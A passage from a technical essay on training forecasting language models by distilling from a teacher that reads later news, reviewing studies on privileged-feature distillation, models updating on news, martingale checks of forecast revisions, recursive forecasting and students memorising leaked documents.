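and a variance can't be negative. The proof compares all the data sets that would produce the same chain. The least-squares estimate differs from one of them to the next, but its average over them equals the chain's estimate. Both methods are right on average, and the chain scatters less.

With one follow-up visit, the gain disappears if x₂ determines y exactly, as the final vote on a bill would. It also disappears if x₂ follows exactly from x₁ and preserves all its information, because the later data then add no new information.

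The guarantee fails when the links aren't linear. In an example from the paper, x₁ is positive, x₂ = x₁², and y = √x₂ plus noise, so y is x₁ plus noise. Least squares estimates this relationship correctly, but the chain fits a straight line to each of two curves. If x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the lines pass through zero, their slopes are 0.75 and 1.25, and the product stays near 0.94 instead of 1 even with more data.

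Mixing in true outcomes can limit such bias. Karlsson and colleagues show that a student that gives weight w to the outcomes and 1 − w to the chain's predictions learns

θ̂_mix = w θ̂_OLS + (1 − w) θ̂_chain.

When the theorem's conditions hold, the error of this mixture lies between the errors of its two parts, so w = 0 is best. When the chain is biased, a well-chosen w does at least as well as either part alone. A developer who trains on old forecasting questions knows the outcomes, so they can also use such a mixture.

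The researchers tested these methods on hourly readings of fine-particle pollution from five Chinese cities. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain, for models trained on 200 examples. Each cell shows R² for forecasts 6 hours ahead, then 12 hours ahead. Both kinds of student trained on a mixture of soft targets and true outcomes.

| City | Least squares | Chain | Student of the chain | Student of a teacher that saw the later readings |
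|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 0.64 / 0.37 | 0.64 / 0.40 | 0.65 / 0.41 | 0.65 / 0.41 |
| Shanghai | 0.58 / 0.29 | 0.62 / 0.33 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.60 / 0.31 |
| Shenyang | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.68 / 0.52 | 0.66 / 0.52 |
| Chengdu | 0.63 / 0.35 | 0.65 / 0.42 | 0.67 / 0.43 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| Guangzhou | 0.45 / 0.07 | 0.49 / 0.05 | 0.49 / 0.07 | 0.46 / 0.07 |
| Average | 0.59 / 0.32 | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.61 / 0.35 |

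The later readings helped a little. The method in the right-hand column is the closest to the forecasting method, because its teacher predicts from the actual later readings. Its average R² is 0.01 higher than that of least squares at 6 hours and 0.03 higher at 12. These differences are small, given that the R² of a single method in a single city had a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.14 across random training samples. In the 24-hour forecasts the paper discusses, the chain did consistently worse than least squares. The researchers suspect that the errors in its links compound over a longer period.

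The gains were larger in medicine, where data were scarcer. With 80 participants from an Alzheimer's study, least squares predicted the test score after four years with an R² of −0.02, slightly worse than guessing the average every time. The chain reached 0.14 with one follow-up visit and 0.25 with three. A version that assumed the same link between every pair of visits reached 0.39. With 220 participants the gap narrowed, with least squares at 0.45, the chain at 0.49 and the shared-link version at 0.50. The chain also improved predictions for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, but there the shared-link version did no better than ordinary training, perhaps because patients' treatment changes over time.

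In a follow-up study, *Efficient learning of nonlinear prediction models with time-series privileged information*, Jung and Johansson (2022) extended the chain to nonlinear models, including neural networks, and tested them on motorway traffic, Alzheimer's data and simulated images. Later data reduced the variance of the predictions in every experiment, but the chained models had more bias. Distillation from a teacher that saw the later measurements did no better than ordinary training, but a single network that predicted the outcome from every time point, using shared layers to process the measurements, worked well.

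### How late the teacher's data should be

Distillation does not help when a linear teacher is fitted by least squares to both the early and the later data, and a linear student then trains on the same examples using only the early data. The teacher's errors are uncorrelated with the early data, so a student fitted to the teacher's predictions learns exactly the formula it would have learned from the outcomes. To do better, the student needs extra examples without outcomes, or a teacher with knowledge from elsewhere. A frozen language model is such a teacher, because it learned to read news before it saw any of the forecasting questions.

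In *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022) train models to rank an online shop's search results by how likely a customer is to buy each product. A click is strong evidence of a purchase, but the shop learns of it only after showing the results. Their teacher model uses clicks and other later features to label all the searches, including the many that led to no purchase.

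They find that a more informative later feature first helps the student and then hurts it. Their linear model has n examples with outcomes and m without. The student sees d_x early features, and the teacher sees d_z later features as well. Let V be the variance that all the later features contribute to the outcome, V_z the part from those the teacher sees, and σ² the remaining noise. Apart from a small extra term, the expected squared error of the student's coefficients is

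d_x (σ² + V − V_z) / (n − d_x − d_z − 1) + d_x V_z / (n + m − d_x − 1).

Giving the teacher one more later feature moves some variance from the left fraction to the right one, where the m extra examples average it out. But it also shrinks the left denominator, because the teacher has to estimate another coefficient from the same n outcomes. The paper's simulation has ten later features, with weights from 10 down to 1, and a σ of 15. With those values and invented sizes of 10 early features, 30 examples with outcomes and 1,000 without, the formula gives an error of 321 if the teacher sees no later features, 200 if it sees the six strongest, and 254 if it sees all ten.

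Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Amazon's search logs. The table gives ranking quality relative to a model trained without a teacher.

| Later data the teacher saw | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Product's position on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Clicks | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Additions to the cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |
| One teacher for each of the three | – | 1.112 |

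The teacher that saw additions to the cart was the best single teacher, but its student did slightly worse than the students of the other two teachers that saw later data. These students differ by less than 0.01, and the paper gives no error margins for the differences. In a more convincing, controlled test on public search data, the researchers created an artificial later feature and made it more and more predictive until it was identical to the outcome. The student improved at first and then got worse. By the end, the teacher was reproducing all the random noise in the outcomes.

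Only part of this applies to a language model. The frozen teacher doesn't estimate coefficients from the forecasting questions, so the shrinking denominator is not a problem. But as in the bill example, late documents give noisy targets, while early ones leave the targets dependent on the teacher's judgement. The best date is probably somewhere in between, and the teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to it. A developer could train one student using documents from the first quarter of the period before the deadline, another using documents from the first half, and so on, then compare the students on questions from a later period.

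The combination of three teachers suggests that one could also average the teacher's forecasts from several dates. If the teacher is calibrated at every date, its average forecast over similar questions is the same at each date, so mixing dates would not bias the student.

The teacher also needs the early data. On three public data sets, students of a teacher given both early and later features ranked results 3.7% to 9.5% better than models without a teacher. When the teacher was given only the later features, the student ranked results worse than the model without a teacher on two of the three data sets, by 5.4% and 15.0%. A teacher given only the early features improved the student's ranking by at most 1.0%, so most of the gain came from the later data rather than from distillation itself.

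### A teacher that recognises seizures

Gunasekaran, Kembay and colleagues (2024), in *A Predictive Approach To Enhance Time-Series Forecasting*, place the teacher a few steps ahead of the student in time. They call this Future-Guided Learning. The student at time t trains on the loss

L = α · (loss on the true outcome) + (1 − α) τ² · D_KL( teacher at t + k ‖ student at t ),

where α sets the weight of the true outcomes and τ softens both distributions. This is forward KL, and α = 0 corresponds to training on soft targets alone.

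One test used a simulated chaotic series, the Mackey-Glass equation. The student predicted values 2 to 15 steps ahead, while the teacher predicted the same values from data that ended one step before them. Both predicted which of 25 equal intervals the value would fall in. The mean squared error was 4.09 without a teacher, 3.64 with soft targets alone and 3.56 with an equal mixture of soft targets and outcomes. With 50 intervals, the mixture reduced the error by 23.4% and soft targets alone reduced it by about 22%, excluding one horizon where the model without a teacher failed badly. The student therefore needed few or no true outcomes. However, the equation contains no randomness, so a long enough past determines the future of the series, whereas it does not determine a vote in parliament.

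The other test was seizure prediction from recordings of brain activity. The student had to recognise the half-hour that ends five minutes before a seizure, and its teacher had learned to detect seizures in progress. Averaged over 12 patients, the student's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.58 for the same type of network trained without a teacher. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

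For patient 23, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.67, and the rate of false alarms rose from 0.20 to 0.50. This decline may be due to chance, because the AUC varied widely between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of more than 0.2 both with and without the teacher. The average gain is also hard to interpret. For four patients, the network without a teacher scored between 0.12 and 0.42, much worse than guessing, which suggests that its training had gone wrong. For the other eight, the average rose from 0.72 to 0.85, half the overall improvement. The researchers also picked the best α for each patient, but they describe only training and test data, with no separate data for making that choice.

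The seizure teacher probably received no later data. Gunasekaran and colleagues describe feeding each segment of a recording to both the teacher and the student. A second data set, from five dogs and two people, contains no labelled seizures, so they used teachers trained on seizures in other dogs and people. The average AUC still rose from 0.78 to 0.85. The teacher's advantage therefore seems to have come from what it learned about seizures in training, rather than from later data on the same patient.

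### Later clicks and a gate on disagreement

The recommender system of Tang and colleagues uses one network as both student and teacher. The student predicts a user's next choice from the user's earlier choices, while the teacher also sees the later choices, but not the one it has to predict. The teacher learns from the true choices, and the student trains only on the teacher's soft targets, with forward KL.

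The researchers tested this on Amazon reviews of video games and music and on Yelp reviews of businesses, with three types of network. Ranking measures improved by an average of 19.8% over ordinary training and 9.9% over the best rival method in each setting. In one case, the share of users whose next choice appeared among the model's top ten suggestions rose from 4.55% to 5.38%. The student's gain was about half of the teacher's. The student also improved on cases where the log contained no later choices, so it had learned something more general than how to guess missing later choices.

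Part of the method is a gate that skips some of the training examples. For each example, the system computes the disagreement

d = D_KL( teacher ‖ student ),

and it keeps the example only if d is at or below a chosen percentile of the batch. Tang and colleagues reason that a large disagreement means either that the teacher relies on later data the student can't replace, or that the student isn't ready for the lesson. On video games, the best gate kept 80% of the examples, and the share of hits in the top twenty was about 7% higher than without a gate. On Yelp, the gate made little difference.

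The same gate would damage probability forecasts. In the bills example, the teacher forecasts 99% after good news and 10% after bad news, and the student forecasts 72%. Their disagreement is 0.28 for a bill with good news and 0.85 for one with bad news. Out of 100 bills, 30 get bad news. If the gate drops the 20 bills with the largest disagreement, all 20 are bills with bad news. The teacher's average forecast for the remaining 80 is 87.9%, so the student moves up to that. If the gate drops 30 bills, it removes every bill with bad news, and the student learns to forecast 99%.

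If 72.3% of such bills pass, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.200 to 0.225 with the milder gate and to 0.272 with the stricter one. Always answering 50% would score better than the stricter gate, at 0.250. A student whose forecast before training was 55% would end up in the same place. The gate would at first drop bills with good news, but the remaining bills would still pull the student's forecast upward. Once the forecast passed about 57.5%, the gate would drop bills with bad news instead.

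A forecaster has to learn how often surprises happen, and this gate removes surprises from the training data. The gate did no visible harm of this kind in the recommender because the tests there scored only the order of the suggestions. A developer who wants to skip hard questions could use a rule based only on the April prompt, such as leaving out a whole subject on which the teacher and student usually disagree. That would not change the average target for any remaining question.

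### Better ranking with worse probabilities

Most of these experiments can't show whether the student's probabilities are right. The AUC, for instance, depends only on how the predictions are ranked. If a model that predicted only 55% or 72% instead predicted 99% and 99.9%, respectively, its AUC would stay the same.

An exception is *Calibration-compatible Listwise Distillation of Privileged Features for CTR Prediction* (Gui, Cheng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers needed good probabilities because advertising prices depend on them. They predicted clicks on adverts at Alibaba and relevance in two public search data sets. Their teacher also saw the other items on the page, which the system has not yet chosen when it makes its prediction. This information is privileged, but it is not news about later events.

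Training with the usual cross-entropy loss on each item did not worsen the student's calibration. On one public data set, the average gap between predicted and observed rates fell from 0.0481 to 0.0454, and on the other it was almost unchanged, at 0.163. The researchers also tried a loss called ListMLE, which trains the student to copy the order in which the teacher ranks the items. On the first data set, ListMLE raised a ranking score from 0.686 to 0.702, while cross-entropy raised it to 0.691. However, ListMLE also increased the calibration gap to 0.0588. At Alibaba, ListMLE made the log loss 0.78% worse, while cross-entropy did not change it.

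This agrees with the theory that training with cross-entropy gives the student the right average, but it doesn't fully test it. Gui and colleagues also trained their students on true outcomes, which would have corrected some of the teacher's errors in a way that training on soft targets alone cannot.

A language model can store a news event in its weights, such as the committee's decision of 12 May, and recall it later. None of the models in these studies could do this. The pollution model of Karlsson and colleagues learns one weight for each early measurement, so it cannot store what happened on a particular day. The recommender of Tang and colleagues is much larger and could memorise some users' habits, but it can only rank items from a fixed list.

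## How well a frozen model forecasts once it has read later news

With the usual losses the student learns the average of the teacher's forecasts, so it also learns the teacher's mistakes in reading news. Take the bill again, where the right forecast is 99% after favourable May news and 10% after unfavourable news, and the model's own April forecast is 55%. Suppose the teacher moves only half as far as it should, to 77% or 32.5%. Its average is then about 64% instead of 72.3%, and the student's forecast also moves half as far as it should. If p₀ is the model's early forecast, m the correct one, and k the share of the proper distance that the teacher covers, the student learns

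p₀ + k(m − p₀).

A teacher that ignores the news has k = 0 and teaches nothing. One that overreacts has k above 1, and its student overshoots.

### How far models move when news arrives

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* compares how models and people revise their forecasts. Its questions come from Metaculus, a website where users publish probabilities and revise them as events unfold. A new comment under a question often means something has happened, so the researchers searched news from the week before each comment and kept the headline that best matched it. Each model forecast once as of the day the question opened, and again as of the headline's date with the headline in its prompt. The study has 1,613 pairs of question and headline.

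The researchers scored the model's revisions against the crowd's. They argue that scoring against outcomes would have been unfair because a forecaster who rightly called an event unlikely would lose points whenever it happened. The study reports three measures of agreement. For example, if the crowd moves from 60% to 65% and the model from 60% to 70%, the directions match, the squared difference between the two changes is 0.0025, and the model's squared distance from the crowd grows from zero to 0.0025.

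The six models were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The best one matched the crowd's direction (up, down or still) 35% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. All six ended up further from the crowd after reading the news. The researchers describe the models' shifts as heavily underresponsive, which means a k well below 1 in the formula above.

Part of the failure comes from having to produce numbers. When the researchers asked only whether the headline should raise, lower or not change the forecast, the best model's agreement rose to 49%. The ten-point answer scale may also have hidden small changes, but a measure based on the models' word probabilities, which ignored changes under five points, did no better.

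Giving the models every update since the question opened, instead of only the latest one, lowered agreement from 35% to 32% in one of the larger models and from 34% to 30% in another. With the full series, the models more often predicted a rise where the crowd's forecast had not changed. Even showing them the crowd's forecast brought no measurable improvement.

### Where news helps and where it misleads

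Larger models do better, but not on every subject. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2025) asked GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 150 prediction-market questions, both with up to ten news excerpts and without any. The table shows the four models' average accuracy.

| Subject | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
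| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Each subject has only 25 questions, so a single question changes a model's accuracy by four percentage points, and only the larger differences deserve attention. GPT-5 gained accuracy in four subjects and did not lose accuracy in the other two, while Claude 3.7 lost accuracy in four.

Accuracy is more reliable here than the study's Brier scores, some of which can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, so its Brier score could be at most 0.34, even if it was completely certain of every wrong answer, but the study reports 0.40. GPT-4.1 had to give an answer and a confidence, and the scoring treated the confidence as the probability of "yes", so a confident "no" probably counted as a confident "yes".

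The models' explanations show how news misled them. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model first predicted no, then switched to yes after reading headlines that called such a rise likely, though no government had enacted one. In another case, a model misread a question about applications to an academic programme called MATS as one about the Mid-America Trucking Show, because the search had returned articles about trucks.

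*The Corroboration Illusion* reports a more consistent error, which a teacher would pass on to its student. On the paper's 500 questions, of which 15% resolved to yes, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters forecast an average of 33% without news. With news, the average rose to 49% and the Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, no better than always answering 50%. The model ranked the questions slightly better with news, so it had learned something from the articles, but it treated almost any coverage as a reason to expect the event. Its forecasts averaged 20% when the search found no usable article and 46% when it found three to five.

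Reading the articles one at a time and taking the median forecast improved the score to 0.222. Combining a prompt that stressed base rates with stricter article filtering brought it to 0.184. The same model still did better without any news than with either approach.

These two studies used news from before the forecast date. Later news is often more decisive and may be easier to interpret, but if it gives only a committee's hearing date, the teacher has much the same difficulty.

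More recent systems do gain from gathering evidence. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) studies models trained to research a question in stages and give a probability at each stage. On 229 questions from the public benchmark ForecastBench, one model's Brier score improved from 0.200 at the first stage to 0.160 at the last, with little change over the final quarter of its research. Unlike a typical frozen teacher, however, these models had already been trained to forecast.

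Long prompts have their own problems. In the games studied in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models at first revised their beliefs about an opponent roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, but their revisions followed the theorem less closely as play went on. Long prompts can also repeat evidence, as when ten articles report the same committee vote. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) tried asking a model how typical each new finding would be if the event were going to happen and if it were not, then combining the ratings by Bayes' theorem. Multiplying the ratings without adjusting for overlap counts the same evidence more than once. A developer might therefore do better to give the teacher two or three distinct articles than everything the search returns.

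### Articles that exist because of the outcome

Even a teacher that reads perfectly can mislead the student if the search results depend on what happened. A search can find articles about an event that occurred, but often nothing is published when an event doesn't occur.

Suppose 100 ministers are in similar trouble on 1 April, and 10 of them resign by 30 June. The model must forecast whether each one will resign by that date. In May, newspapers report growing pressure on 8 of the 10 who resign and on 18 of the 90 who stay. If a developer keeps only the questions with at least one May article, 26 remain, and 8 of those ministers resign. A perfect teacher's forecasts for these 26 questions average 31%, which is correct for them. The student sees only the April prompt, so it learns to forecast 31% for any minister in this position, about three times the true rate of 10%.

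Keeping all 100 questions solves the problem only if the teacher lowers its forecast when a search finds nothing. Of the 74 ministers without an article, 2 resign, so the right forecast for each of them is about 3%, and the average forecast over all 100 is then the correct 10%. If the teacher instead treats the empty search as no information and stays at 10% for these ministers, the student learns to forecast 15%. The developer should therefore include in the teacher's input the dates and newspapers the search covered, and the fact that it found nothing.

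The Metaculus comparison shows how easily this selection can happen. It pairs questions with news by starting from users' comments, so it leaves out weeks when nothing happens, which should often lower a forecast. This omission does little harm in a study of how models react to news, but a training set built the same way would teach the student that something usually happens.

### Testing for predictable revisions

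Before outcomes are known, a developer can check whether a model's forecasts obey the martingale property. One check looks for revisions that the earlier forecast predicts. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit the line

Δb = β₁b + β₀,

where b is the earlier forecast and Δb the revision that follows. A rational forecaster's slope β₁ should be zero. A positive slope means that high forecasts tend to rise further relative to low ones, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. A negative slope is a sign of overreaction, because extreme forecasts tend to come back.

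Six models reasoned about forecasting questions, online debates about values, and decisions on academic papers, and a separate model scored the opinion expressed at each step. When a model reasoned alone, the slope of the change in opinion against the previous opinion was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. On forecasting questions the slope averaged 0.037 per step, so the gap between a forecast that started at 90% and one that started at 10% widened by about three points in one step. Set-ups with slopes further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

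The models in this test received no new evidence as they reasoned. Kim and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues had earlier found violations too, in artificial tasks such as random number generation. In their own repeated-answer test, Kim and colleagues reduced the drift by fine-tuning, without losing accuracy, so a developer might improve the teacher this way before freezing it.

The other check uses Augenblick and Rabin's equality between belief movement and uncertainty reduction. The procedure in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) is to subtract the fall in uncertainty from the total squared movement in each of many forecast series, then test whether the average difference, called excess movement, is zero. Suppose a teacher reads three articles about the bill and its forecast goes from 55% to 75%, then to 50%, then to 80%. The squared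 movements add up to 0.193, while uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls by only 0.088. One series isn't enough to show a bias, but an average excess near 0.1 over many bills would mean that the teacher overreacts to individual articles.

The two checks are closely related. For a move from p to p′, a little algebra reduces the excess to

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (p′ − p)(1 − 2p).

Excess movement is positive when the forecast moves toward 50% and negative when it moves away, so it detects the same kind of drift as the slope does.

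Random variation in the model's answers distorts both checks. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies them to models that plan experiments, notes that noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the movement at every step. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, two runs of the same forecaster on the same questions differed by 6 points on average. If that noise is roughly bell-shaped, it adds about 0.006 to the movement per article, or 0.06 over ten articles. That is over a third of the 0.166 movement that genuine May news produces in the bill forecast. Noise also pushes the slope downward, because a first forecast that is high by chance tends to be followed by a lower one, so noise is unlikely to explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

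Passing both checks doesn't show that a model is a good teacher, because a model that ignores all news never revises its forecast and so passes both. If a model fails, only actual outcomes can show which forecast was wrong. For example, if its forecast is 55% in April and averages 72.3% after the May news, the April forecast may have been too low, which the training should correct, or the model may interpret the May news too favorably, in which case the training would do harm.

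### The best AI forecasters in 2026

The small models in some of these studies are far behind the current best systems. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model's Brier score at 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments (lower is better). By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* could no longer distinguish several systems statistically from superforecasters. On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, according to an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times.

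Metaculus also runs a regular contest between the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters. The bots' score relative to the professionals, where zero would mean equal skill, rose from −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) finds the summer gap far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

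Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity result. The company, whose superforecasters work for paying clients, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, with little chance to revise. It also suspects that the systems copy the market prices they see. Dominus (2026) found that none of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters, human or AI, had clearly beaten those prices as of August. A candidate teacher that repeats a market price in its prompt may therefore score well without being able to interpret the news.

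Many of the leading systems also combine several models and run their own searches, whereas the teacher here is one model with one prompt. The nearest equivalents in the contests are Metaculus's own bots, which each give one model a news summary and a standard prompt. Metaculus reports that only one of them reached the top 20 in the spring 2026 tournament. The gap may be closing, since Astral Codex Ten, a blog that follows forecasting, estimated in November that general models were about six months behind the specialised systems.

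Prediction markets may forecast better than the teacher when a question is close to its deadline. *TimeSeek* (2026) found that models with web access did worse relative to prediction markets as the deadline approached, probably because prices respond to news continuously while a model searches only occasionally. Where a market exists, a developer can compare the teacher's forecast with the market price on the date of the latest document the teacher has read. If the forecasts are usually far from the price, the teacher is probably misreading the news.

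### Freezing the teacher or letting it improve

A frozen teacher never gets better at reading news. Periodically replacing it with the current student could help, at least if the teacher underreacts to news. In the opening example, the student reaches 64% after one round. If each new teacher starts from the student's latest forecast and again moves half the remaining distance to the correct 72.3%, the next two rounds bring the student to 68% and then 70%.

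The same repetition magnifies a bias. Suppose each teacher also adds 5 points of unwarranted optimism. With a frozen teacher the student ends at 69%. With a teacher replaced after every round it heads for 82%, because it settles only where the pull of the news cancels the added optimism:

k(m − p) + b = 0, so p = m + b/k.

The slower the teacher is to respond to news, the larger the bias becomes.

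In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared schedules for updating the teacher. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chemistry questions, with a teacher that saw a successful answer or other feedback. The table gives the share of correct test answers.

| Teacher | After 100 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at the start | 69.7% | 72.5% |
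| Copied from the student every 2 steps | 22.5% | – |
| Copied from the student every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0% |
| Moving average, 4% of the student per step | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Copied only after the student has improved | – | 80.6% |

Copying the student into the teacher every 50 steps worked best at first. But the student was unstable when it was copied at step 150, and by step 189 it was producing repetitive text and no correct answers. This happened in all three repeated runs. The moving average avoided a sudden collapse, but the student's outputs became steadily more random. Freezing the teacher was safe but scored about eight percentage points lower than the best schedule.

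The best schedule used correct answers. It replaced the teacher only if the student's recent rewards had risen by a set amount, enough steps had passed, and the length of the student's answers had not become erratic. Without the reward condition, the run collapsed at step 218. A forecaster has no such reward until its questions resolve, so a developer needs some past questions with known outcomes to improve the teacher safely.

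### Why a chain of forecasts needs real outcomes

For a question about 2030, a developer might train a model's forecast this year to match its forecast next year, train next year's to match the following year's, and so on. *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post by Arun for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a similar chain for models that try to do well only on what a developer can check soon after they answer. For example, in August the model predicts the forecast it will make in September about a November election. In September, the developer rewards the model based on how close its prediction was to its new forecast. The developer repeats this each month until the election result determines the final reward.

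Arun compares the scheme to temporal difference learning, a standard method in which each estimate learns from the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the present forecast, V(s′) is the next one, and α is the size of the update. The intermediate reward r is zero and the discount γ is one, so the update moves the present forecast toward the next one. Distillation from later news makes the same kind of update, with the teacher's forecast as V(s′).

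The last target in the chain has to be a real outcome. Otherwise, a model could forecast 50% every month and match its next forecast perfectly without using any information about the election. The November result is used to correct the October forecast, which is then used to correct September's, and so on back to August.

Biases can also build up along the chain. Suppose a model has a slight pull toward optimism, which acts like a bonus of c·p added to its score for a forecast of p. Let q be the forecast it expects to make next. Under the Brier score its best choice is

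p = q + c/2,

so each link adds the same amount. With c = 0.04, twelve monthly links add 24 points. Under the log score the best choice satisfies

p = q + c·p(1 − p),

which for an unlikely event multiplies the forecast by about 1/(1 − c) at each link. With c = 0.1, twelve links turn a 2% chance into almost 7%. Arun notes that this growth is linear in one case and exponential in the other, and expects training to counteract it, since each biased forecast produces an error that training can penalise. But that correction depends on having a real outcome at the end, because forecasts that share a bias can agree with one another.

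If the teacher stays permanently frozen and reads the later documents directly, its bias enters training only once and does not build up, but nothing removes it. For a question about 2030, the developer can only estimate the bias from similar questions that have already resolved, and hope that the teacher makes the same mistakes on both.

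## Experiments in which the student comes to remember the documents

The same kind of training can store the teacher's documents in the student's weights. Some researchers do this on purpose to update a model's knowledge. Their results show how easily a forecaster could learn what happened in May instead of learning to judge the evidence available in April.

### Teaching a model about the disasters of 2025

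Shenfeld and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles on nine natural disasters of 2025, including the Myanmar earthquake, Hurricane Melissa and the July floods in central Texas. All nine happened after the knowledge cutoff of their model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They asked GPT-5 to write 100 question-answer pairs about each article, and to make each question depend on several details.

The teacher's prompt contained the question, the article and the answer, while the student's contained only the question. The student wrote a response, and training moved its probabilities for each word toward the teacher's. Training typically took four passes through the questions.

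The researchers then tested the student on new questions about the same articles, and GPT-5-mini graded the answers. Strict accuracy counts only answers with every detail right, while lenient accuracy also counts incomplete answers that contain nothing false. A third test used indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

| Method | Strict | Lenient | Indirect questions |
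|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles themselves | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| Distillation from the informed teacher | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| No training, but the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The student never saw the articles, yet it did almost as well as a model that had the relevant article in its prompt. It also learned far more than the model trained on the articles' text. The contents of later documents can therefore end up in the student's weights even if the documents never appear in its prompt.

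A forecasting teacher would not normally have the answer to the question. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave their teacher only the article, the student's strict accuracy was 75%, lower than when the teacher also had the answer, but the student still recalled a great deal. They also updated the teacher's weights to follow the student's, which gave better results than keeping the teacher frozen.

### Invented facts and a frozen teacher

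A student can still learn to recall facts nearly perfectly when its teacher is frozen. *MixSD* (2026), a study of how to add knowledge to a model, used facts about invented people, places and organisations, which no model could have known beforehand. In one version, a frozen copy of the model read the fact and wrote an answer, and the student trained on that answer. Another version used on-policy distillation, with eight student responses per question.

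Each cell in the table gives the share of trained facts the student recalled, followed by its average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Parameters | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | Text from the frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0% / 56.5 | 99% / 14.3 | 99% / 5.1 | 96% / 8.6 |
| 4 billion | 0% / 82.6 | 100% / 43.2 | 100% / 60.6 | 99% / 76.4 |
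| 8 billion | 0% / 72.2 | 100% / 46.1 | 99% / 61.8 | 100% / 66.7 |

Every method stored the facts but reduced the model's general ability. The smallest model lost nearly all of it. A forecaster that memorises its training questions might likewise lose some of the reasoning ability it needs for new ones.

*MixSD* is named for a method that picks each word of the teacher's text at random, either from the frozen model with the fact in its prompt or from the same model without it. Even when 70% of the words came from the model without the fact, the students recalled between 71% and 85% of the facts. So a developer who removes most traces of the later news from the teacher's text could still produce a student that remembers it.

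### One history for each question

In these experiments, the student could lower its loss only by storing the facts, because a model can't work out how many people died in an earthquake by good judgement alone. A forecasting student, however, can lower its loss either by judging the early evidence better or by memorising the teacher's prediction for each question.

Memorising can lower the loss much further. In the bills example, the teacher gives 99% after favourable news and 10% after unfavourable news. A student that forecasts 55% for every bill has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.653. If it learns the right forecast, 72.3%, its loss falls to 0.590. If it learns the teacher's forecast for each individual bill, the loss falls to 0.137. Better judgement therefore lowers the loss by 0.063, and memorising lowers it by a further 0.453, about seven times as much.

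The averaging result doesn't prevent this, because each real bill has only one history, so the student gets the same target every time it sees that bill. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) makes this criticism of on-policy self-distillation in general. Without the privileged text, the best a student can do is give the teacher's average answer, but the loss compares it with the teacher's answer for one particular text at a time.

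Once the student forecasts 72.3%, the updates from favourable and unfavourable news cancel out on average in weights that affect all bills alike, but not in weights that respond to the name of one bill. The student therefore starts to memorise individual bills. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes the same sequence in training on problems with reference answers. The useful part of the updates dominates at first, but as the student approaches the teacher's average, the part specific to each example dominates instead, and the student starts to link particular questions to particular answers.

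Remembering the documents may also harm a model's performance. *CEPO* (2026) found that two self-distillation methods left models scoring below the untrained baseline on four of five benchmarks. It attributes this to leaked information, but the scores alone can't show that the leak was the cause.

*PAST* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a student learns nothing from a perfect teacher. The student writes a string of random bits, and the task is to make them all the same. The teacher knows the last bit of the student's string and predicts that bit at every position, so it would always succeed if it wrote the string itself. But the student can't infer the last bit from what it has written so far, so under forward KL it does best to keep its original probabilities. This hidden bit is random in every new string. If a prompt always came with the same hidden bit, the student could learn it,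 just as it can learn the fate of a bill it sees repeatedly.

### How repetition and timing affect recall

A simple model shows the effect of repeated updates on the same bill. In this model, the log-odds of each forecast are the sum of a part common to all bills, which already gives the right average of 72.3%, and a part specific to each bill, which starts at zero. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the common part held fixed, one update moves the forecast to 72.8% for a bill with favourable news and to 71.0% for a bill with unfavourable news. After 20 updates, the forecasts are 80% and 49%, which means the student has partly memorised the two histories.

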